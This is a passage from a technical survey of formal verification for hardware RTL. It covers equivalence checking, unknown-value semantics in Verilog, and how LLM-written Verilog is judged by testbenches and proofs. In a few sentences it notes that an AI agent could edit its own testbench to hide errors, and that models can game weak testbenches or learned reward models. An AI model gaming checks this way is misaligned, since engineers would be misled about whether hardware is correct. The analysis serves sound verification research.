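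Some mistakes in a harness only cause false failures, but others let faulty hardware pass. Suppose the RTL adds c1 instead of c2 in its last step, so that each result includes the c of the next operation. The harness above would catch this because it leaves the later inputs free. A harness that applied the same inputs in every cycle would miss the bug, since both operations would have the same c.

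The language model can also make the same timing error in both the circuit and the harness. In FormalRTL, it infers from the specification how many cycles the hardware should take. If it wrongly infers four instead of three, it may write a four-cycle circuit and a harness that checks the result in cycle 4. The proof will succeed, even though the circuit delivers its correct results one cycle too late for the rest of the chip. Li and colleagues give the model examples of good harnesses but report no independent check of the ones it writes.

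The result of an equivalence check also depends on which outputs it compares. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a circuit for multiplying and adding pairs of 8-bit numbers with a version in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The two were equivalent when the result had 8 bits but not when it had 32, because the circuit extended the signs of intermediate values differently. Sign extension affects only the upper bits, so a harness that compared just the lowest eight would miss the difference.

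A harness written by an AI model weakens the guarantee from "this RTL computes what the C program computes" to "this RTL passes a comparison that the AI model chose". The stronger guarantee is fairly easy to restore, because a harness may be ten lines long when the RTL is a thousand, so an engineer can read it or write it. EquivFusion automates part of the checking by pairing inputs and outputs by name and stopping if their number, names or types disagree. An engineer can also break the design on purpose and confirm that the check fails. Kubavat keeps a set of such tests, including one with the wrong latency.

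### What makes a reference model trustworthy

A perfect comparison can't correct an error in the reference model. Koelbl and colleagues say that creating this model is one of the biggest challenges for many designers. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic is the easiest case, because IEEE 754 defines the results and independent teams have implemented it. SoftFloat is the usual reference model, and HECTOR supports it. HiFloat8 has no comparable history of standardization and independent implementation. Li and colleagues wrote its C models by hand, so their proofs establish that the RTL matches their own understanding of the format.

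Signed arithmetic in C can also make a reference model unreliable. The multiply-add program avoids this problem by converting `a` to a 32-bit unsigned number before multiplying. Without that conversion, C would treat both numbers as signed integers, which usually have 32 bits and go up to 2,147,483,647. The product 65,535 × 65,535 is 4,294,836,225, which exceeds that limit. C does not define what happens when a signed calculation overflows, so one compiler might give the expected answer and another might not. Kubavat made this mistake in a reference model, and tests with a single compiler never revealed it. The proof revealed it because Kubavat's tool requires that no undefined operation can occur.

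Kubavat also describes a real case in which a checker had the same error as the program it checked, a SystemVerilog-to-SystemC converter. In SystemVerilog, adding two 8-bit numbers and halving the sum can drop the carry, so 255 and 255 give 127. C++ keeps the carry and gives 255. The first version of the checker interpreted the generated C++ by SystemVerilog's rules, so it approved two wrong models. The new version applies C++ rules and builds the other side of the comparison without the converter's code. In an experiment that altered number types in the generated code, 17 of the altered models that compiled behaved wrongly, and the new checker accepted none of them.

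Language models now write reference models too, as in *ChatModel* (2025). If the same language model also writes the RTL, it may misread the specification the same way in both, and the equivalence proof will then pass despite the error.

Some AI hardware should be checked for acceptable error rather than exact equality with its reference model. *Precision Unveiled* (Kamble, Choradia and colleagues, 2025) points out that processors and accelerators give slightly different results because their number formats and calculation methods differ. It proposes using formal methods to prove that the error stays within an agreed limit, which someone still has to choose.

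### Doing without the C++ model or without the proof

Mohanty, Viswambharan and Gadde (2025) argue in *Formal that "Floats" High* that engineers should compare RTL directly with reference RTL, because C models introduce translation work and mismatches in meaning. They checked a floating-point adder against a SystemVerilog reference that follows the same steps. This let them prove first that both designs align the fractions in the same way, and then that equal aligned fractions lead to equal results. The proof exposed an error in the adder, which didn't compare the fractions when the exponents were equal. After correcting the design, they deliberately inserted eight faults, and the properties caught all of them.

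The shared structure made the proof easier, but it also makes the reference less independent, because a designer who misunderstands a step may get it wrong in both versions. The theorem covers only numbers in standard form, so it leaves out subnormals, the slowest case for Mukherjee and colleagues. *CREST* (2019) offers a compromise by translating a C reference model into bit-for-bit equivalent Verilog, so engineers can keep the C model and use ordinary RTL tools.

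Other systems keep the C program and replace the proof with tests. *Shift-Left High-Level Synthesis Verification via Knowledge-Augmented LLM Agent* (Xiao, Lang and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier step, in which engineers rewrite ordinary C so that a synthesis compiler accepts it. A language model writes a testbench for each version, a solver finds inputs that reach untested branches, and the system compares the outputs. On 107 pairs of programs, the tests covered an average of 98% of statements, branches and function calls. The two testbenches supplied identical inputs for 95% of the pairs, but this figure does not measure whether the programs behaved the same way.

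Xiao and colleagues describe their method as an approximation to formal proof, but high coverage can be very weak evidence that arithmetic is correct. The multiply-add function has one statement and no branches, so a single test with every input set to zero achieves full coverage.

Simulation can find errors that a proof can't. Kubavat tried the converter on 2,184 modules from open-source hardware projects. Of these, 1,185 converted and matched the original RTL in random simulation, and the checker proved 600 of those equivalent. The simulations exposed three bugs in the program that reads SystemVerilog. Both sides of the proof relied on that program, so both contained the same errors.

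## Don't-care conditions, unknown values and unspecified behaviour

Many references allow more than one correct output for some inputs, although the comparisons so far have mostly assumed exactly one. For example, a controller with three states needs two registers, which can hold four values, so the controller never uses one of those values. The designer may not care what the circuit would do in that fourth state, and can leave the output free. Engineers call an input or state with a free output a don't-care condition. A proof against a reference with don't-care conditions is still useful, but it doesn't show that the two designs always give the same output.

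### How synthesis uses the freedom

In Verilog, a designer marks an output as free by assigning it the value x. Turpin (2003), in *The Dangers of Living with an X*, gives an example from Arm, shortened here:

```verilog
always @*
  case ({i1, i2})
    2'b10:   o1 = 1'b0;
    2'b11:   o1 = 1'b1;
    default: o1 = 1'bx;   // when i1 is 0, either value will do
  endcase
```

When i1 is 1, o1 must equal i2. The two rows where i1 is 0 are free, so there are four correct circuits:

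| i1 i2 | Required o1 | i1 AND i2 | i2 alone | i1 XNOR i2 | (NOT i1) OR i2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 | x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Synopsys's synthesis program produced the second circuit, which just connects o1 to i2. If the designer had specified 0 in both free rows, the circuit would have needed an AND gate.

Synthesis doesn't always deliver the saving. Turpin found that the same program built a three-way selector with redundant gates even though the RTL left every unused input free. He argues that the risk of a hidden bug outweighs the usual gain, and that designers should keep only the don't-cares they can prove the circuit never reaches.

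### Two kinds of error in simulation

*X-Propagation Woes* explains that a synthesis program treats x as "don't care", while a simulator treats it as "unknown", as the SystemVerilog standard defines it. A simulated signal can be 0, 1, x, or z, where z means that nothing drives the wire. Designers write some x values, and the simulator produces others, for example in a register before its first reset.

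A real wire carries 0 or 1, so an ideal simulator would try both values whenever it encountered an x. Verilog instead treats x as a separate value with fixed rules, so a simulation can give a definite value where the hardware's could differ, or an x where the hardware's value is certain.

X-optimism means that the simulation gives a definite value where the hardware could produce either. Suppose o1 controls a second block:

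```verilog
always @*
  if (o1) o2 = 1'b0;
  else    o2 = i2;
```

When the condition of an if statement is x, Verilog takes the else branch. With i1 = 0 and i2 = 1, o1 is x, so the simulation gives o2 = 1. In the synthesised circuit, o1 equals i2, so o1 is 1 and o2 is 0, as it is for every other input. A test that requires o2 to reach 1 will pass on the RTL and fail on the netlist.

Sutherland's *I'm Still In Love With My X!* describes a program counter whose "load" input is unconnected. In simulation, the else branch runs and the counter counts correctly. On a real chip, the floating input might read as 0, and the counter would load garbage on every clock cycle.

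X-pessimism is the opposite error, where the simulation gives x although the hardware's behaviour is certain. This circuit halves the frequency of a clock:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) q <= ~q;
```

The register q starts as x. The inverse of x is also x, so q stays at x for the whole simulation. A real register would start at 0 or 1 and then alternate, and the divider would work either way. This pessimism doesn't hide bugs, but engineers can waste a lot of time tracing a harmless x.

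Verilog's conditional operator, `sel ? a : b`, matches the hardware's behaviour more closely. If sel is x, it gives x only in the bits where a and b differ. Turpin recommends it over if statements for combinational logic. Sutherland disagrees, because nested conditional operators are hard to read and the operator can still hide an x when the condition is several bits wide.

### Conformity and equality

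EQY lets an x in the reference match any value, so two designs can both pass a check against the same reference and still disagree with each other on every input. For example, if the reference has a single output that is always x, a design that always outputs 0 passes, and so does one that always outputs 1.

Such a check therefore tests conformity, that is, whether the new design does something the reference permits, rather than equality. YosysHQ calls the relation a refinement and warns that it isn't symmetric: whatever holds for the reference under every choice also holds for the new design, but the reverse isn't guaranteed.

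Turpin describes the same distinction in two commercial tools as they worked in 2003. In Formality's default "consistency" mode, only an x in the new design could cause a failure. A stricter "equality" mode also tried both values for each x in the reference. Conformal, then a Verplex product, treated x as a don't-care on both sides by default, so a reference output of 0 matched an x in the new design. Arm noticed this when comparing Verilog with a translation into VHDL, another hardware language. Turpin expected Verplex to change the default.

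Both defaults passed the circuit with o1 and o2, even though its netlist fails a test that its RTL passes. This result is correct in that synthesis only chose values the RTL had left unspecified, but it doesn't reveal that the RTL simulations tested a behaviour the chip doesn't have. EQY's documented rules also pass the circuit, because o2 is x in the reference when i1 = 0 and i2 = 1.

Strict equality catches the problem but also reports false mismatches, since a combinational checker can't determine whether the circuit ever reaches a given x. Turpin advises starting with the strict mode. If a comparison fails in that mode but passes the looser check, the engineer should accept it only after proving that the x values responsible are unreachable.

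### Chains of machine rewrites

IBM's practice of checking each revision of a circuit against the previous one seems well suited to AI agents, which may rewrite a circuit hundreds of times. When the circuit has don't-care conditions, the result of each check depends on how the checker treats x.

Suppose each rewrite is checked against the previous version. If an x in the previous version matches any value, but an x in the rewrite must work as both 0 and 1, then a rewrite can replace an x with a 0, but a later rewrite can't turn that 0 back into an x. The last version therefore still conforms to the first, though the two may not be equivalent.

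If x matches anything on both sides, two approved steps can change an output from always 0 to always 1, because Zero passes as equivalent to Free and Free passes as equivalent to One. Rewarding an agent for smaller circuits could be enough to cause this drift, since every added don't-care gives synthesis more freedom to remove gates.

EQY blocks that particular route, but its documentation implies a subtler gap. It reads the reference with x as a third value, and reads the new design with every x replaced by an arbitrary 0 or 1. A design in the middle of a chain is therefore read in two different ways. Consider one with an uninitialised register:

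```verilog
reg r;
always @(posedge clk) r <= r;   // r never receives a known value
assign b = r & ~r;
```

When this design is checked as the new design, r is either 0 or 1, so b is always 0 and the design matches Zero. When it is the reference for the next step, r is x, so b is also x and One matches it. Unless the tool simplifies the expression first, b again changes from 0 to 1 over the chain even though each check passes. Comparing the final version directly with the original would expose the change.

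Checking every version against the original avoids accumulated drift, but successive versions can still differ from each other. If a neighbouring block depends on Zero's output, replacing Zero with One will break it, even though both conform. Turpin warns that this also happens with ordinary tools, where a bug can stay hidden until a new release of the synthesis program fills in the don't-cares differently.

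An engineer can avoid all of these problems by choosing a value for every free output before the rewriting starts. In EQY, the setundef command can replace each x with a constant. However, the agent can then no longer take advantage of the freedom to choose those values.

### Where simulation and synthesis disagree

Designers introduce many unknown values without writing x. A common cause is a case statement that doesn't cover every input:

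```verilog
case (sel)   // synopsys full_case
  2'b00: y = a;
  2'b01: y = b;
  2'b10: y = c;
endcase
```

Without the comment, y keeps its old value in both simulation and synthesis when sel is 11. Synthesis adds a latch, a simple memory element, to hold that value, which is probably not what the designer wanted. The comment is a directive that marks the list of cases as complete, so the synthesis program can drop the latch and choose any value for y. The simulator ignores comments and still keeps the old value. Cummings (1999), in *"full_case parallel_case", the Evil Twins of Verilog Synthesis*, warns that such directives are most dangerous when they work, because the synthesized circuit can then behave differently from the simulation.

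A companion directive, parallel_case, asserts that no two entries can match at once. According to Intel's *Quartus® Prime Standard Edition User Guide*, the directive removes the priority that the first matching entry has in simulation. Turpin reports an example from Arm in which two select lines could both be 1 at the same time. The RTL gave the HSize signal the value 10, but the netlist merged both entries into 11, which the bus rules forbid. Formal checking of the bus rule found the error before the product shipped.

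The table shows the default treatment of these and other cases, drawn mainly from Sutherland, Cummings and Turpin.

| In the RTL | Verilog simulation | Synthesised hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Register with no reset | x until it loads a known value | Starts at 0 or 1 |
| Read beyond the end of an array | x | Some definite value |
| Write to an array with an unknown index | Nothing changes | May overwrite an entry |
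| Illegal state, with a default that assigns x | x | Whatever synthesis chose |
| Incomplete case, no default | Keeps the old value | Latch keeps the old value |
| Incomplete case with full_case | Keeps the old value | Whatever synthesis chose |
| Overlapping entries with parallel_case | First match wins | Several entries may act at once |

Equivalence checkers don't always report these mismatches. They can be set to follow the directives too, and then they accept what synthesis did. A combinational checker also can't trace an x through a register. Turpin's example uses a casex statement, in which an x in the data matches anything. A register receives a byte with six x bits, and one casex entry matches only one of the 64 ways to fill them in. Simulation always selects that entry and outputs 1, but 63 of the 64 possible netlists output 0. Even in strict mode, the checker reports the output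 as equivalent and shows a difference only at the register, where an engineer could easily dismiss it.

SystemVerilog itself leaves some behaviour unspecified. If two blocks write to the same variable at the same simulation time, the last write takes effect, but the order of the writes may differ between simulators. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) found that many such constructs produce no warning, so two correct simulators can silently produce different results for the same design. RTL has an exact meaning only if its author avoids these constructs.

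### Finding and removing unknown values

Several simulators offer an X-propagation mode that departs from the standard to reduce optimism. When a condition is x, the simulator evaluates both branches and merges the results. Tech Design Forums' *X propagation* describes two settings for this mode in Synopsys's VCS, one close to a gate-level simulation and one closer to real hardware. The modes differ between simulators because no standard defines them. Wood (2022), an engineer at Graphcore, estimates from experience that these modes catch about 95% of the relevant bugs, and recommends simulating the netlist to find the rest.

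A formal tool can cover every input instead. KiranKumar and colleagues compare a design with itself, replacing each x with 0 or 1 in one copy and leaving it free in the other. For the circuit above, the tool would find that o2 can differ between the copies when i1 = 0 and i2 = 1. If the outputs never differ, synthesis can fill in the x values in any way without affecting them. The check needs accurate constraints to exclude inputs that can never occur, which caused many false reports for the Intel team. *Qihe* (2026) demonstrates that tracing unknown values can also expose malicious logic hidden behind them.

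Property checkers can prove that an x assignment is unreachable, or that nothing reads the result. Removing don't-cares makes these proofs faster. On one Arm processor core, removing more than 5,500 of them cut an automatic check for unreachable code from a weekend to under two hours.

A reset check finds uninitialised registers by listing those that still hold x after reset. Engineers can also repeat the simulation with random starting values. *Practical Approach Using a Formal App to Detect X-Optimism-Related RTL Bugs* combines reset analysis with a formal search for x values, and describes real bugs that X-optimism had hidden in a power controller and an audio block. These cases matter because Arm began its own investigation before any netlist had failed in this way.

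For unknown conditions, Sutherland prefers assertions that report an x where it first appears. An engineer can write a similar assertion for an illegal state:

```verilog
assert (!$isunknown(sel)) else $error("sel is unknown");
assert (state != 2'b11)   else $error("illegal state");
```

Turpin warns that adding checks for x throughout a design can produce a flood of errors, 99.9% of them false alarms. Newer versions of the language replace the synthesis directives with keywords such as unique and priority, which the simulator also reads. Cummings explains in *SystemVerilog-2009 Enhancements* how these keywords help simulations expose false claims about a case statement.

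Converting every x to a number can hide design errors rather than fix them. The testbench library cocotb once had a setting that turned x into 0, 1 or a random value. ktbarrett (2024), in *Removing COCOTB_RESOLVE_X*, welcomed the removal of this setting because it had hidden such errors. An AI agent that can edit its own testbench could make the same conversion in one line.

### How often machine-written RTL has these faults

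Nobody appears to have published a count of these faults in RTL from current models. *HaVen* (2025) lists a forgotten default among typical errors, and *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) lists incomplete assignments that create latches, but neither list shows how common the fault is.

The nearest measurement is in *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* by Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues (2026), who ran three small open models (1.1 to 8 billion parameters) on 50 tasks. Of 450 runs, 300 produced synthesisable Verilog, but for state machines the share was only 43.1%, even with a repair step aimed partly at missing defaults. In traffic-light controllers, the models repeatedly left out the default branch. These designs passed simulation because the testbench never entered an unlisted state, but then failed synthesis. Chakravertty and colleagues don't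 count this fault separately, and the models they tested are far weaker than those behind Design Conductor.

A language can rule out some of these mistakes no matter who writes the code. *Arch* (2026) describes a compiler that rejects unintended latches and requires an explicit reset policy for every register, although that policy can be "none".

People make the same mistakes, including in reference designs. *TuRTLe* (2025) reports problems in six human-written solutions from each of two standard benchmarks, VerilogEval and RTLLM. Some were state machines with an incomplete case statement and no default. The team repaired these by adding a default that led to an arbitrarily chosen valid state. That makes the reference complete, but a strict equality check against it could now reject a correct design that handles the unused state differently.

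## Testbenches and equivalence checks as judges of machine-written Verilog

Researchers who measure how well language models write Verilog need to judge thousands of answers automatically. Most use simulation, but a weak testbench can accept a faulty design. A few use equivalence checking, which can reject a correct design if the check is too strict. On one large set of real chip designs, the two methods disagreed about most of the answers that compiled.

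### Scoring by simulation

VerilogEval, a standard benchmark, has 156 tasks from HDLBits, a website of Verilog exercises for learners. Many exercises relied on diagrams and tables, which the language models of the time couldn't read. According to *From English to ASIC* (2024), the benchmark's developers rewrote the exercises as text by hand for one version and had GPT-3.5 write descriptions from the solutions for another. According to *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026), a testbench runs the model's circuit in the Icarus Verilog simulator on a fixed list of inputs, and the circuit passes if its outputs match those of a reference solution. RTLLM, which has about 50 larger designs, and CVDP (Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems) also use testbenches.

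Researchers usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. They generate n answers to a task, count the c answers that pass, and calculate:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen answers all fail. If 5 of 20 answers pass, pass@1 is 25% but pass@5 is 81%.

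High scores reported in 2026 depend heavily on how many attempts each evaluation allows. *VHDLSuite* (2026) and Collini and colleagues report the success rate of single attempts. *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passes. In *EvolVE*, Hsin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 revise its designs in a search that could test 300 candidates per task. Zheng and colleagues describe VeriTrace, in which one agent studies the simulated signals to explain a failure and another repairs the code.

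| System | VerilogEval | RTLLM | What counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 53.2% | Single attempts | *VHDLSuite* |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 87.3% | 55.2% | Single attempts | *VHDLSuite* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.7% | – | Single attempts | Collini and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 93.6% | – | Any of 5 attempts | *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* |
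| DeepSeek-R1 with search | 98.1% | 92% | Up to 300 candidates | Hsin and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with VeriTrace | 100% | – | Repairs guided by the testbench | Zheng and colleagues |

The studies used different versions of VerilogEval, and newer models have since replaced all those tested, so the scores are dated. The two results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 still suggest how much a system gains from repeated access to the testbench that grades it. Extra attempts alone also help. DeepSeek-R1 reached 95.5% with 300 attempts and without the search. Zheng and colleagues point out that VeriTrace's perfect score shows only that the designs match the behaviour the testbench exercises.

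Some of the tasks are also faulty. Hsin and colleagues found that problem 63 in VerilogEval v2 didn't say which way a register should shift, that problem 99 had the wrong port names, and that several reference designs produced undefined outputs. A correct answer can fail such a task, so a system that passes them all has probably guessed what the reference does or learned it from failed tests.

VerilogEval v2 also has too few of the communication controllers, buffers and multi-cycle arithmetic circuits that dominate real design work, so *Veri-Sure* (2026) adds 53 tasks.

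### How a faulty design passes

Khosh Solat, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the model k times*, give an example from ResBench, another benchmark that uses simulation. The circuit calculates an air-quality index from three 8-bit pollution readings. One version has an error in how it finds the smallest reading, so it outputs 355 instead of 354 for the readings 254, 255 and 251. It passed the official testbench, which tries three of the 16.7 million possible inputs, but a SAT solver found the error.

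Khosh Solat and colleagues found that four of seven ResBench modules had designs that passed the same testbench but computed different functions from one another. They also cite RealBench, a 2025 benchmark with a formal checker, which reported that 44.2% of the GPT-4 Turbo designs that passed RTLLM v2's testbenches failed formal verification. Some of those failures may be harmless differences in behaviour that the specification left open.

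### VeriThoughts and scoring by proof

An equivalence check needs a trusted design for every task but no testbench. In *VeriThoughts*, Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues (2025) used equivalence checks to turn about 25,000 existing Verilog designs into questions and answers. A Gemini model wrote a question for each design, DeepSeek-R1 answered it, and the open-source tool Yosys compared the answer with the original. This produced a training set of about 20,000 examples, each labelled as matching or not, and a separate benchmark of 291 questions. FormalEval also scores generated Verilog with formal checks instead of hand-written tests.

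An expert then examined 100 of the examples and found no errors in the 50 where the two designs matched. In the other 50, the question was wrong in 33 cases, DeepSeek-R1's Verilog in 8, and both in 9. So a failed proof usually meant that the Gemini model had described the original design badly. The designs that failed to match were also longer, typically about 50 lines compared with 24, so keeping only the matches would favour easy tasks.

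A benchmark with a stricter judge isn't necessarily harder. Collini and colleagues tested 18 models on VerilogEval v2 and VeriThoughts, and most scored higher on VeriThoughts, which has the stricter judge. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, passed 91.0% of single attempts on VeriThoughts and 67.0% on VerilogEval v2. The models ranked similarly on both benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.87, but a small model trained on VeriThoughts data scored 76.4% on VeriThoughts and only 42.5% on VerilogEval v2.

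The format of a model's answer can affect its score as much as the circuit design does. When Collini and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rewrite each specification before answering it, the model's VeriThoughts score fell from 92.5% to 51.4% because it had started adding a testbench to its answers, which broke the automatic evaluation. Removing the testbench restored its performance.

### NotSoTiny and the gap between the two judges

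The largest comparison of the two methods, *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis et al., 2025), draws on 1,572 projects from Tiny Tapeout, a programme that lets hobbyists, students and engineers share the cost of manufacturing small chips. For each module in a usable project, the researchers deleted the module's contents and asked a model to restore them from the rest of the design. After they removed duplicates and designs that their checker couldn't process, 1,114 tasks remained. The average solution has 118 lines, compared with about 17 in VerilogEval and 38 in RTLLM.

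They first ran the projects' own testbenches on the output of three models, and 95–97% of the answers that compiled passed. They then used equivalence checking to compare the answers of 11 models with the original modules. The table gives the results for the four best models and a small one. Yosys divides each design into partitions, and the last column gives the average share that matched.

| Model | Compiled | Proved equivalent | Partitions matched |
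|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (480 billion parameters) | 86.8% | 23.4% | 66.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% | 20.9% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7% | 20.7% | 59.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 76.6% | 19.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 13.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |

Even for Qwen3-Coder, the checker proved equivalence for only about 27% of the answers that compiled. Much of the gap between the simulation and equivalence results comes from weak testbenches. The median project's tests covered 67% of its code and contained a single assertion, so many testbenches hardly checked the outputs. Only about 26% of the testbenches had more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage. On CVDP, which has better tests, more than half of the answers that compiled failed in simulation.

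The equivalence scores probably understate what the models could do with a proper specification. The model has to infer the missing module's behaviour from the surrounding code, which might not reveal, for example, a tune or picture stored in the module. The check also rejects sensible alternatives, such as a module that responds differently to an input the rest of the chip never sends. Ghorab and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, all from 2025 or earlier.

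### When a design fails a comparison with itself

Ghorab and colleagues narrowed 3,062 tasks to 1,114 by running their checker on each original module and a copy of itself, and keeping the tasks where it reported a match. Every design matches its own copy, so the other 1,948 results reflect limits of the automatic setup rather than faults in the Verilog. Registers without a reset are one possible cause, because the checker can give the two copies different starting values. Khosh Solat and colleagues had to exclude 26 of VerilogEval's 156 problems because the designs had registers but no reset.

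Unlike IBM, a benchmark that runs one script on thousands of modules can't rely on experts to retune the tool. Comparing a module with its own copy is also the easiest check, since all the internal signals correspond. A prover that passes this check may still fail to prove equivalence for a correct answer with a different structure, and the benchmark would then count that answer as wrong.

### What Yosys's induction command proves

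For modules with registers, Ghorab and colleagues used the Yosys command equiv_induct, which applies a form of k-induction. They describe it as proving that the two designs agree from reset and then continue to agree, up to a limit of 30 cycles. According to the command's built-in help, however, it proves that two circuits will not diverge once they have agreed for N cycles in a row. It doesn't prove that they agree for the first N cycles after reset, and the help text suggests using simulation to gain confidence in that.

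This design outputs q, which changes at every clock tick:

```verilog
reg q = 0;                       // the other design starts with q = 1
always @(posedge clk) q <= ~q;
```

The two versions satisfy the condition in the help text because, if they ever agreed, they would agree from then on. But they start with opposite values, so they never agree.

A reset input usually closes this gap. The proof covers every input sequence, including a reset that arrives after N cycles of agreement, and it fails if the two designs' outputs then differ. The risk remains for registers that depend on their power-up values.

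As with any k-induction, a cycle limit that is too low only makes the command fail to prove some equivalent designs. It doesn't make the command accept designs that agree for 30 cycles and then diverge. The 30-cycle limit is therefore less worrying than Ghorab and colleagues suggest when they warn that the check may miss bugs that take longer to appear.

### Training models with equivalence checks

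Published systems seem to use equivalence checks mainly to choose training data, although a check could also provide the score in reinforcement learning. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) reports that "equivalence checking" between DeepSeek-R1's answers and the original code helped select 3,100 examples for reinforcement learning. Hsin and colleagues say the same system uses a testbench generator, so the term apparently means comparing simulation results rather than proving equivalence.

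*QiMeng-SALV* (2025) also uses simulation. It feeds random inputs to a generated module and a reference, then compares their signals one by one, so that a model can learn from the correct parts of a faulty design. *VERIRL* (2025) replaces testbench results with a learned model that scores the code directly. This reintroduces the risk that the model in training learns to get high scores for incorrect code.

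Using a proof as the reward would avoid that but create other problems. If an inconclusive result counted as a failure, training would favour designs that resemble the reference, because those are easiest to prove equivalent. The reward would also penalise a model for departing from the reference's behaviour where the specification leaves that behaviour open.

DeepRTL2, a 2025 language model for several RTL tasks, can estimate without a solver whether two pieces of code have the same function. The estimate may help decide which pairs to check first, but it can't replace an equivalence check because it provides neither a proof nor a counterexample.

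### Counterexamples as instructions for repair

Equivalence checking is easier to use when a model is changing an existing circuit. In *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026), four agents take turns trying to reduce a design's power consumption. A sequential equivalence check compares each submission with the original design and returns any errors to the agent. A submission that passes must also use less power than the last accepted version, add no more than 10% to the original area and meet the target clock rate. If ten attempts fail, the system discards that agent's changes.

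*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns a netlist back into readable RTL. It splits the netlist into small pieces and gives each to a separate agent. If a rewritten piece fails its check, the agent receives a counterexample and can try twice more. If both retries fail, the system keeps the original gates. A weak model therefore makes the result less readable but not less correct. The two final proofs for a whole design together took a median of 2 seconds and at most 251 seconds. Li and colleagues' FormalRTL also uses counterexamples for repair, but its reference is a C program.

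*SpecLoop* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same feedback to correct English descriptions of existing circuits. A language model writes a specification from the RTL, then writes new RTL from that specification alone. EQY compares the new RTL with the original. If they still differ after repeated attempts to rebuild the circuit, the model receives the counterexample to help it revise the specification. It doesn't see the counterexample when rebuilding the circuit, because the counterexample could reveal details that the specification omits.

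In one example, the original circuit was a counter that resets only on a clock tick, but the first specification described it as resetting immediately. The counter rebuilt from that specification therefore gave 0 where the original gave 10, and the model used this mismatch to correct the specification.

Chang and colleagues scored the specifications by having GPT-5 Codex rebuild each circuit and running the benchmark's testbench on the result. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the specifications, the success rate on VerilogEval rose from 86.5% for a single attempt to 94.0% with full feedback, but on RTLLM it rose only from 76.7% to 80.0%. Full feedback gave the best or joint best result in nine of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Telling the model only that it had failed was often useful too.

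A specification that passes gives the model enough information to rebuild the circuit, but it describes what the circuit does, which may not be what its designer intended. If the original counter should have reset immediately, SpecLoop would have replaced a correct sentence with a description of the bug.

### Comparing a model's answers with each other

For new circuits without a reference design, Khosh Solat and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers and using a solver to check whether they all compute the same function. If they don't, at least one must be wrong, provided the specification allows only one behaviour.

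An earlier system, VRank, groups answers by their outputs on a machine-written testbench, so it can't distinguish two designs that differ only on inputs the testbench doesn't include. The solver can, and it can also prove that designs written in different styles are equivalent. For a circuit that counts the 1s in three bits, it proved that a chain of additions, a simple sum and an eight-line table were equivalent.

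Khosh Solat and colleagues tested the idea on VerilogEval v2, using eight answers per problem from the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder. They excluded a quarter of the problems, for reasons such as missing resets and faulty references, and obtained clear results for 110. They used VerilogEval's reference designs for grading, but not for comparing answers with each other.

| | All eight correct | At least one wrong |
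|---|---|---|
| All eight equivalent | 44 | 3 |
| Answers differ | 0 | 63 |

The comparison flagged 63 of the 66 problems with at least one wrong answer. It raised no false alarms, but this is little evidence for the method, because the grading accepted only answers equivalent to a single reference, and such answers must also be equivalent to each other. When all eight answers agreed, they were correct in 44 of 47 cases, which is a more informative result. A stronger model would probably produce conflicting answers less often, but these results don't show whether its remaining errors would be easier or harder to detect.

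In the other three cases, all eight answers were wrong. One task required a circuit that processes a number of any length, one bit at a time, but every answer collected the bits in a 32-bit register. The solver correctly found the eight circuits equivalent, but they were all based on the same misunderstanding of the task.

Different models can share an error too. Khosh Solat and colleagues examined nine commercial models' answers to the ResBench task of implementing ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Of the 23 wrong answers that compiled, 22 computed the same wrong function. These designs compared the input with an unsigned zero, which makes Verilog treat the input as unsigned, so negative numbers passed through unchanged. The one-sentence specification omitted the fact that the input was signed. The researchers planned to test whether adding such facts to specifications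 would repair the designs, using specifications reworded without new information as a control.

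## Formal property verification, bounded proofs and capacity limits

When a new circuit has no reference design, engineers can still write properties that it must satisfy and try to prove them. A model checker takes the RTL and a property, then searches for either a run from reset that violates the property or a proof that no such run exists. It usually finds one or the other on small circuits. On larger ones it often stops with a partial result, and engineers have to decide how much to rely on it.

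### Two rules for an arbiter

An arbiter decides which of several clients may use a shared bus. Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025), in *Large Lemma Miners*, give a small one as an example. The registers req0 and req1 record the requests of two clients, ack0 and ack1 grant them the bus, and robin decides who goes first when neither has it:

| Requests | Current grant | Next grant |
|---|---|---|
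| Neither client | Any | None |
| One client | Any | That client |
| Both clients | None | Client 0 if robin is 0, otherwise client 1 |
| Both clients | One client | The other client |
| Both clients | Both clients | None |

Any arbiter should obey two rules: it never grants the bus to two clients at once, and it eventually grants every request. Engineers mostly write such rules as SystemVerilog assertions, which Zheng and colleagues say about 80% of projects that use assertions have adopted. For client 1, the rules are:

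```verilog
one_grant: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
             !(ack0 && ack1));
served:    assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
             req1 |-> s_eventually ack1);
```

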